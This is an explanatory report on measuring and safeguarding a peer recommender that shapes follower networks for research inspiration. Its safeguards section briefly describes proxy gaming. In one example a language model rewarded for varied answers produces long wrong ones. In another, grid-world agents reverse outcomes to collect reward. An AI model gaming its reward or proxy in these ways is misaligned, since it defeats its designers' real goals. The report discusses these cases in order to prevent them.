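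Trencséni gives an approximate formula for networks without very popular members. If *s* is the strength of peer influence, where 1 is the level at which posting grows without limit, and *φ* is the proportion of links that stay inside clusters, then

$$\text{share of launch effect reported} \approx \frac{1-s}{1-s\varphi}$$

With *s* = 0.5, the test measures 50% of the effect if it randomises individuals (*φ* = 0), 67% if half the links stay inside clusters, and 91% if nine tenths do.

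A creativity recommender makes this harder because it may suggest people outside a student's usual circle. In Trencséni's simulations of features that added links, clusters worked well when the new links connected friends of friends in the same cluster, but not when they connected random people. The designer could restrict recommendations to a student's own cluster during the trial, but this would test a weaker version of the system. Communities that are already separate are a better choice.

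In the SocialMuse trial, each group of 18 egos had its own follower counts and pool of ideas, so treated egos could not affect control egos. The drawback is that the evidence about structure comes from only ten networks per condition. The published analysis also counts each network's five rounds as separate observations, although egos often keep the same alters, so the standard error of 0.01 for the difference in Gini coefficients is probably too small. But even if five rounds gave no more information than one, the standard error would be about 0.025, and the difference of 0.07 would still be nearly three times as large. It is safe to conclude that offering SocialMuse's recommendations made the networks more even.

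### Measuring during, late in and after the trial

A short trial can show the opposite of the long-term effect. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, friend-of-friend recommendations at first made the number of links per person more equal than it would have been without them, but later made it less equal. Inequality rose most sharply after the recommender was switched off.

The early fall seems to conflict with the evidence from Twitter. This is probably because the simulated recommender gave every friend of a friend the same chance of being recommended, whereas a random walk is more likely to reach people with many followers.

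The later rise occurred because members who were present while the recommender ran kept the extra links it gave them. Suppose 100 people have ten links each, and a recommender gives each of them ten more. Everyone still has the same number, so the Gini coefficient is 0. The site then switches the recommender off, and 100 newcomers join with ten links each. Half the members now have 20 links and half have ten, so the coefficient is 0.17 (ignoring the links that newcomers add to existing members), even though the recommender treated the original members equally. Without the recommender, everyone would have ten links and the coefficient would be 0.

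This delayed effect shrank when Zhang and colleagues made people drop an old link for each recommended one they accepted. The effect could not have appeared in SocialMuse's trial, because its egos always follow exactly two alters, but it could appear on a platform where recommendations add to the people a user already follows. The designer can check for it by also calculating the coefficient separately for people who joined at about the same time.

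Links also persist because they lead to other links. Suppose a recommender connects Ana and Ben. Farah then joins, meets Ben, and finds Ana through him. The link between Ana and Ben is a direct effect of the recommender, and the one between Farah and Ana is an indirect effect. Both links remain when the recommender is switched off, and newcomers can find people through them.

To separate direct from indirect effects, Zhang and colleagues reran their simulations without letting newcomers find friends of friends through recommended links. In these runs, the group measures returned faster towards their natural course. In the full simulations, the proportion of friend-of-friend links that depended on earlier recommendations grew with the length of the intervention and did not fall afterwards. Indirect effects also became more important relative to direct ones over time.

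A real site can't rerun history, but it can record whether each link began with a recommendation. It can then count the spontaneous links between people whose only earlier connection ran through a recommended link. The count is a rough upper estimate of this kind of indirect effect, since some of those people would have met anyway.

The simulations are strong evidence that these errors can happen, but weak evidence of how large they would be on any particular site. The networks were small and artificial, existing members formed new links only through recommendations, and each scenario had only five runs. The results also depended on details of the setup, since the similarity recommender raised clustering when members of a group differed from each other but lowered it when they were much alike.

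### What random choice would produce

Even if egos chose alters completely at random, some alters would end up with more followers than others. The expected Gini coefficient for 18 egos who each follow a random pair of six alters takes four steps to estimate:

1. Take any two alters, A and B. Of the 15 possible pairs, four include A but not B, four include B but not A, and seven include both or neither. Each ego therefore changes A's lead over B by +1 with probability 4/15, by −1 with probability 4/15, and otherwise by 0.
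2. This change has an average of 0 and a variance of 8/15. For 18 independent egos, the variance is 18 × 8/15 = 9.6, so the standard deviation is 3.10.
3. If the lead is roughly normally distributed, its average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.798 × 3.10 = 2.47 followers.
4. The 30 gaps in the Gini formula add up to about 30 × 2.47 = 74, and 74 divided by 432 is about 0.17.

Individual networks would vary around this value, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Two egos would share 0.67 alters on average.

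| Network | Average Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Random pairs | 0.17 |
| SocialMuse | 0.25 |
| Free choice without recommendations | 0.32 |

Baten and colleagues compared SocialMuse's average coefficient with zero, but random choice would give 0.17. SocialMuse's networks were still more concentrated than chance, which suggests that egos continued to favour some alters.

SocialMuse's average also lies between the other two, which is where partly followed random recommendations would probably put it. A rough calculation indicates how many egos would have to follow them. The square of the coefficient is approximately proportional to the variance of the gaps between alters. Chance contributes about 0.17² = 0.029 to the control networks' 0.32² = 0.102, which leaves 0.073 for the egos' shared preferences. If a proportion *q* of egos followed random pairs instead, the contribution from preferences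 would shrink by a factor of (1 − *q*)². Setting

$$0.029 + 0.073\,(1-q)^2 = 0.25^2$$

gives *q* of about 0.32. If only a third of egos had accepted random recommendations, the networks might have been as even as SocialMuse's.

### The arms missing from the trial

No group in the SocialMuse trial received random recommendations, so some of the benefit may have come from recommending anyone at all. Any suggestion might have led egos to reconsider a habit, look more carefully at an alter, or spread out.

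Two experiments on cooperation show how much this can matter. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) had groups of 16 people play a game in which helping their contacts cost them money. A system suggested which links to make or break. By the last round, the cooperation rate was 77.7% with a trained system, 57.0% with random suggestions and 42.8% without suggestions. Random suggestions thus produced about two fifths of the trained system's gain. But people in the groups without suggestions couldn't change their links, so some of the gain from random suggestions may come from the freedom to do so.

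Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, let people change some links in every condition. Without software agents, cooperation fell from 65.1% to 36.4%. When agents offered extra, randomly chosen opportunities to make or break links, it held steady (67.2% at the start and 68.1% at the end). Cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7% when agents offered links to cooperative people, but rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when they offered chances to drop uncooperative contacts.

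Neither experiment measured creativity, and SocialMuse's control egos could already replace both alters every round, so they had less to gain from extra opportunities. *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (2024), which used a task closer to seeking inspiration, reports that more random peer recommendations helped people take in more varied views. A follow-up to the SocialMuse trial should therefore include five arms.

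| Arm | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- |
| No recommendations | The starting point for the other arms |
| Random pairs | Compared with none: the effect of recommending anyone |
| The two most followed alters | Compared with SocialMuse: whether it does better than simply promoting popular people |
| Prediction without network features | Compared with SocialMuse: whether network features improve ideas, spread followers, or both |
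| Full SocialMuse | Compared with random pairs: the value of the prediction |

All four kinds of recommendation should carry the same neutral message, such as "Suggested for you". Telling people that a random pair was "Recommended for better inspiration" would be dishonest, and using different messages would confound the comparison.

Random pairs would probably spread followers at least as evenly as SocialMuse but improve ideas less, because 60% of them would include at least one of the two weakest alters. In the experiment with reversed follower counts, egos who followed weak alters had fewer original ideas. If random pairs matched SocialMuse on both measures, a site would have little reason to build a prediction model.

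Such a trial would have to be larger than the original. If the average coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.05 across networks, each arm would need about 25 networks, or 450 egos, to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 between two arms. Reusing the same alters in all five arms would make the comparisons more precise.

### Simulation before launch

Simulation is an easy way to reject bad designs and find out which measures to monitor. It helps to run each simulated network twice from the same random seed, once with the recommender and once without, so that less of the difference is due to chance. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) uses matched seeds to vary only the time at which recommendations begin. It presents its results as patterns to test on real sites, not as advice for deployment. Random changes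 to the network are another useful baseline, as in *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action* (2023).

The model by Ahmed and Baten is a promising base for creative groups because its simulated people generate ideas. It also quantifies stimulation. When the overlap between two people's first sets of concepts was 0.10 higher, the recipient reached 0.58 fewer new concepts after taking inspiration. A designer would have to add rules for how people choose partners, change links and respond to recommendations. The test of shared sources also used only highly creative sources and much less creative recipients, so redundancy could differ in a more typical group.

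Language-model agents can produce actual text, but they may not respond to group structure as people do. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared 4,541 ideas from language models with 341 from human teams. Both kinds of team had more creative ideas when their conversations ranged widely, but model teams also benefited from exploring efficiently, while human teams benefited from smooth conversation. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studied research proposals written by groups of agents, uses its measures to compare ways of collaborating, not to gauge absolute creativity. Agents are therefore more useful for choosing which designs to test than for predicting how much people will gain.

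The length of a simulation can also change its result. In simulations by Morini and colleagues, ranking posts by popularity across the whole site at first concentrated visibility among creators more than ranking posts mainly within followed accounts did. In longer runs on networks with a few highly connected members, ranking mainly within followed accounts concentrated visibility more.

The designer cannot learn from any simulation how often real students will accept a recommendation, or whether a professor who loses followers will stop posting. The designer has to make assumptions about both, and it is best to try a wide range of them.

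### A one-page measurement plan

This plan is for the research site. The thresholds are suggested starting points, and the designers should adjust them before launch if communities without the recommender often differ by that much.

1. **Set the baseline.** Choose 50 communities with few links between them and record every measure for three months. Pair communities of similar size and centralisation, then randomly give the recommender to one in each pair. Add 25 communities with random recommendations if possible.
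2. **Keep the versions separate.** Train each version only on data from its own communities, and record which links began with a recommendation.
3. **Measure three times.** Compare the two groups after one month and after twelve. Then switch the recommender off in a random half of the treated communities, and measure these again six months later against the communities that never had it.
4. **Allow for error.** Add a margin for chance and an allowance for bias to each estimated change, and clear a measure only if the total is within the threshold. If the Gini coefficient rises by 0.02, the margin is 0.02 and the allowance is 0.02, the total of 0.06 exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the designers should keep measuring. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, tested a rule of this kind on simulated ride-hailing data. In one scenario, 0.06% of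 the options it selected broke the safety limit, compared with 16% for a rule that used the estimates alone. The cost was that it selected nothing in about a quarter of cases.
5. **Respond to alerts.** If an estimate itself crosses a threshold, stop adding communities until the designers know who gained or lost followers and whether the range of ideas changed.

| Measure | Alert threshold, compared with communities without the recommender |
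| --- | --- |
| Gini coefficient, overall and by year of joining | 0.05 higher or lower |
| Share of follows held by the top 1% | 3 percentage points higher |
| Sources shared by two students in the same field | 10% higher |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.05 higher or lower |
| Share of follows between different fields | 3 percentage points lower |
| Any of these after switch-off | Difference larger than at switch-off |
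| Follows between treated and untreated communities | More than 5% of all follows, which would make the comparison unreliable |

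## Building in safeguards

Every safeguard reduces the recommender's creative benefit, and some reduce one problem but worsen the other. For example, caution about uncertain predictions makes the proxy harder to game but tends to favour people who are already famous. It therefore makes sense to add safeguards one at a time, starting with one for the problem that tests and measurements have found.

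### Crediting novelty only above a quality bar

A quality gate gives an idea credit for novelty only if it also meets a minimum standard. Suppose one student writes four ideas that nobody else had, but experts consider only one of them workable. Another student writes two novel ideas, and experts consider both workable. The first student leads by four to two on a plain count of novel ideas but trails by one to two once the gate is applied.

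The best evidence comes from training language models. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a bonus for varied solutions to mathematics problems. When wrong answers could also receive the bonus, the answers became extremely long and test scores fell. A length penalty shortened the answers but did not restore the scores. Giving the bonus only for correct answers avoided both problems. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also limited its bonus to correct answers, but used a different measure of novelty. Across six mathematics tests, it raised the share of correct first attempts from 47.1% to 51.1%, and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 66.4% to 70.6%.

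Research ideas have no answer key, so a research site would need a way to judge quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a quality gate with a separate bar for each prompt. A scoring model rates five answers from the original model, and the bar is set somewhat above the lowest rating. An answer that clears the bar earns credit for how much it differs from the most similar of five other new answers. With a small open model, variety on open-ended prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48, and average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Adding quality and variety together without a gate was much more fragile. A low weight on variety achieved little, and higher weights reduced accuracy when the model was asked for varied answers.

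The gate didn't protect quality everywhere. On the test closest to a research site, which involved writing the title and abstract of a future paper, quality slipped from 4.25 to 3.96 and variety barely rose. On another test, with the model reasoning before it answered, variety tripled but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Quality may have fallen because the gate's threshold, set near the worst of five ordinary answers, lets through a lot of mediocre work. The researchers also needed separate penalties for long answers and for switching languages.

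For a peer recommender, the main drawback is the work of rating the training data. SocialMuse's 1,440 training examples would contain about 3,600 new ideas if the egos in them wrote as many as the trial's control egos. A strict bar would also reject rough ideas that might have become good ones. Once the system trains on these ratings, they can no longer serve as an independent check.

### Discounting uncertain predictions

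Because the highest prediction tends to be an overestimate, a recommender should trust uncertain predictions less. A simple alternative to the scaling described earlier is to subtract the estimated error from each prediction. In the earlier example, this gives the familiar pair of alters a score of 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1) and the unusual pair a score of 0 (0.8 − 0.8). The designer can estimate the errors by training the model many times on random samples of the data and measuring how much its predictions vary.

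Marking people down for uncertain predictions puts little-known people at a disadvantage, because the model has data on few of their followers. It also sends more students to people who are already popular, so predictions about little-known people stay uncertain. Reserving perhaps 5% of recommendations for people on whom the model has little data would weaken this loop.

The method fails if the error estimates are too small. This can happen for a researcher who is unlike anyone in the data, because the retrained models may all make similar but wrong predictions.

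### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, means picking at random from the best few options instead of always taking the top one. It limits the damage from an option that scores well but is secretly bad. If there are *n* options, option *i* does harm *h<sub>i</sub>* (zero or more), and the system picks evenly from the top fraction *q*, then

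$$\text{expected harm} = \frac{1}{qn}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top}} h_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The last part of the formula is the average harm of a completely random choice. If SocialMuse picked at random from the top three of its 15 pairs, *q* would be one fifth, and the expected harm would be at most five times that average. Always taking the top pair could cause up to 15 times the average harm.

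Choosing at random from the top three pairs reduces the gain. In the earlier example with noisy predictions for 15 pairs, it would yield 0.20 extra ideas, compared with 0.27 for the top pair. But it also gives the designer a continuous experiment, because chance decides which of the three pairs each ego sees. If the top pair does no better than the third, the model's fine distinctions between pairs are not useful.

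Quantilisation works best when gaming is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, ten gamed their scores and filled most of the first ten places. A system that picked at random from the top 100 would recommend one of them at most 10% of the time. If 200 researchers gamed their scores, they could fill the whole top 100, and picking at random would offer no protection.

### Human scores that the system never sees

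Outside experts can keep rating a random sample of ideas every few months after launch, under the same rules as the other held-back measures. Their ratings can reveal proxy gaming even if the designer doesn't know how it happened.

This requires many ratings. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.2 points four times in five takes about 390 ideas from each of the two groups, with one idea per student. With three raters per idea, that is more than 2,300 ratings a round.

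Raters' standards can also drift. Mixing some of last year's ideas into each batch would reveal this if the raters can't tell which they are. If the team adjusts the system after every round until the ratings improve, the ratings become another proxy. A second panel that reports only once a year, on a measure the team hasn't been watching, would be harder to game.

### Limiting how often the site recommends one person

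An exposure limit caps how many recommendations one person can appear in. In the earlier example, a professor with 5,000 followers appeared in about 50 recommendations out of 10,000. A cap of 20 would free about 30 places for other people. The cap would hurt students for whom the professor was the best choice, so the site should give the 20 places to the students whose next-best option is much worse, rather than to whoever logs in first.

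Controlling how much exposure each group gets doesn't control who connects with whom. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a site with 1,000 members, where a majority group made up 65% of members and began with about 30% more connections per person than the minority. With no rule, the majority received 75.5% of the exposure and ended with about 60% more connections per person. A rule requiring equal exposure per person in each group cut the majority's share to 66.3%, close to its share of the population. The gap in connections still grew, but more slowly, because majority members asked for recommendations more often and people were more likely to connect with people they were shown.

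The researchers also tried equalising the expected number of new connections instead of exposure. This nearly balanced the connections people gained by being recommended, but the majority still asked for more recommendations and made more connections from them. These rules covered groups, and a cap on individuals might work differently. Still, an auditor should count both recommendations and the follows that result from them. Neither kind of limit affects the followers people gain without the recommender.

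### Penalties and their baselines

A more general approach is to penalise an AI agent for changing the world, which researchers use to prevent unwanted side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits this penalty into a baseline, the state to compare with, and a measure of distance from it. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state. Attainable utility preservation measures how much the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals has changed.

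A badly chosen baseline can create new problems, as the researchers showed in small grid worlds:

- **The starting state.** A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Eating it would change the starting state for ever, so the agent takes it off the belt. A recommender with this baseline might steer students away from a young researcher who was becoming popular anyway.
- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** An agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so many versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and put the vase back. A recommender might likewise connect two fields that were drifting apart, get credit for the new ideas, and then steer students back into their own fields.
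- **What would have happened without the latest action.** This "stepwise" baseline avoided both problems in the tests. However, earlier changes become part of the baseline, so a network can drift a long way if each step is worth its penalty. Delayed effects also go unnoticed unless the system simulates what happens next.

Computing relative reachability exactly is impractical for follower networks. Even 18 egos, each following one of 15 possible pairs, can form more than 10<sup>21</sup> networks. A designer would have to penalise something simpler, such as the Gini coefficient.

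### A Gini penalty in practice

Suppose 17 egos have chosen, the six alters have 12, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 0 followers, and SocialMuse is about to advise the eighteenth ego. With a penalty of *λ* ideas per unit of Gini, each pair scores

$$\text{predicted new ideas} - \lambda G$$

| Pair | Predicted new ideas | Resulting Gini | Score if *λ* = 2 | Score if *λ* = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top two alters | 3.2 | 0.389 | 2.42 | 1.64 |
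| Bottom two alters | 3.0 | 0.315 | 2.37 | 1.74 |

The top pair leads by 0.2 ideas but raises the coefficient by 0.074 more, so the choice reverses when *λ* exceeds 0.2/0.074, or about 2.7. This threshold depends on the network. With ten times as many follows, one ego's choice moves the coefficient about a tenth as much, so the threshold would be about 27.

The penalty's baseline is perfect equality, although even random choice gives a coefficient of about 0.17. The penalty is also a proxy for low redundancy, and a system can lower it while redundancy rises. If the follower counts change from 12, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1 to 18, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, the coefficient falls from 0.41 to 0.36, but every ego now follows the same star and the average number of alters that two egos share rises from 0.99 to 1.16. Ideas can also become more alike when sources are well spread but weak, as may have happened in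 the follower-count experiment.

### A safe region instead of "lower is better"

Carroll and colleagues suggest keeping changes in users' preferences close to those that seem safe, a less ambitious goal than finding the best outcome. In their simulation of a content recommender, they used two "safe shifts". In one, users' preferences stay as they were, and in the other, they change as they would with random recommendations. They then trained a long-horizon system on the sum of three scores: engagement judged by users' preferences at the time, and by the preferences they would have had under each safe shift.

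| Engagement judged by | No penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The higher sum isn't surprising, since the system was trained on it. The 30% loss of ordinary engagement is the more useful result. A real company would also have to estimate these scores with a model of its users. In the simulation, such a model overestimated the score of the system without a penalty, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked the two systems correctly. The researchers acknowledge that a list of safe shifts will never be complete, so the method also penalises some harmless changes.

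For a follower network, the two reference points could be free choice and random recommendations, which give average coefficients of about 0.32 and 0.17 respectively with six alters. Widening this range slightly to allow for chance suggests a target band of 0.15 to 0.35. Inside the band, the recommender only maximises predicted ideas and is not rewarded for making the network more even.

A quality floor then excludes alters whose ideas outside raters have judged poor. In the example, the top pair would leave the coefficient at 0.389, outside the band. If the alter with no followers fails the floor, the bottom pair is excluded too. The third and fifth alters would give a coefficient of 0.343, within the band. If both pass the floor and their predicted score is 3.1, the ego is predicted to produce only 0.1 fewer ideas than with the top pair. With a Gini penalty of 5, the recommender would still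 have chosen the bottom pair over this one.

The band can't apply at the start of a round, because the first ego's choice always gives a coefficient of 0.67. The band also allows the switch to a single star described above if the coefficient ends up low enough, so the designer should limit shared sources too. Newcomers need to be exempt from the floor until raters have seen enough of their ideas, or it would keep them out indefinitely.

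### Recommending people from other groups

A site can also reserve some recommendations for people in other fields or groups. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies this policy in a mathematical model of job-seeking. In the model, everyone needs one opportunity, members of a privileged group receive more opportunities than others, and people pass spare ones to their contacts. Making a contact takes effort, which a recommendation removes.

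Without recommendations, inequality grew even though nobody preferred their own group, because privileged people had more to offer each other. Recommending links across groups reduced inequality. It also raised total welfare if the groups started far enough apart, because spare opportunities more often reached someone who needed one.

This argument applies only partly to creativity, because a thousand followers can read the same idea but only one person can use a spare job offer. The researchers also say their model doesn't suit posts that reach all of a person's contacts at once. The case for cross-field recommendations on a research site is instead that they could stimulate new ideas and reduce redundancy. The site could test this with little effort by reserving one place per list for a cross-field recommendation that meets the quality floor. Students may ignore these suggestions more often,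 and a distant field may offer ideas that they can't use.

### Refusal and honest explanations

SocialMuse's egos could ignore its recommendations, which protects people from bad ones and helps the designer see which ones seem unhelpful. This protection is weaker if the site automatically follows the recommended people for users or hides the button for declining. Letting people decline also means that a recommender can't guarantee a particular group structure, since those who decline may all choose the same stars.

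A structural safeguard makes it harder to be honest with users about why they see a recommendation. In the penalty example, a *λ* of 4 steers the ego to a pair with a lower predicted score, for the sake of the group. Labelling that pair "Recommended for better inspiration" would be false. A truthful message might be "Few students follow these researchers, and we are trying to widen the range of ideas on the site." Some users will decline for that reason, and they are entitled to. The site should explain its aims before anyone joins and offer a setting to turn recommendations off, so that it gets the proper consent Baten and colleagues call for.

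### Launching in stages, and deciding what is acceptable

A staged launch limits how many people a mistake can affect. The site might begin with two communities, then expand to ten, and then to half of all its communities, pausing at each stage for the structural measurements and expert ratings. The designers should write down in advance which results would lead them to stop the launch. The main drawback is delay, since some structural effects take a year to appear.

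Each stage of the rollout should cover whole communities, because a little-known researcher who is a fresh source when recommended to 5% of a community's students may stop being one when recommended to all of them.

Switching the recommender off may not restore the network, because recommended links remain and lead to others. Before launching the recommender, the site therefore needs a way to reverse its effects. It could ask users after three months whether they want to keep each recommended follow, and remove the ones they decline. Deleting links without asking would be another change to the network that users didn't request.

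Evidence can show what a group structure does, but not how many followers a professor should lose so that students have better ideas. The company shouldn't decide this alone, because it has its own interest in activity and growth. A panel of students, established researchers and little-known researchers could reasonably set the band, the quality floor and the acceptable losses before launch, and publish its reasons. Prominent members may still dominate the panel, or a majority may vote to reduce a few people's audience, so anyone who loses visibility should be able to ask for a review.

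| Warning sign | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Idea counts rise but blind expert ratings don't | Stop the launch, return to the last version that improved both, and look for gaming |
| More of the new ideas are unusable | Raise the quality bar and check the judge against human raters |
| Counts jump after the site introduces a badge or bonus | Remove the reward and fix the number of ideas per person |
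| Top picks get higher counts but lower ratings than other good options | Choose at random from a wider set of good options |
| Unknown accounts with odd posts climb the rankings | Suspend recommendations of these accounts until a person has reviewed them |
| The Gini coefficient leaves its band | Find out who gained and lost followers, and adjust exposure limits if the panel judges the change harmful |
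| The coefficient is in its band but students share more sources | Limit recommendations of the most shared people |
| Sources are well spread but ideas grow more alike | Check whether the sources are weak, and raise the quality floor |
| Groups get equal exposure but the follower gap grows | Compare how often each group requests and accepts recommendations, then set targets for resulting follows |
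| Users decline more often or dispute the reasons given | Correct the explanations and ask users what went wrong |
| The network keeps drifting after switch-off | Keep the recommender off and invite users to review the follows it suggested |
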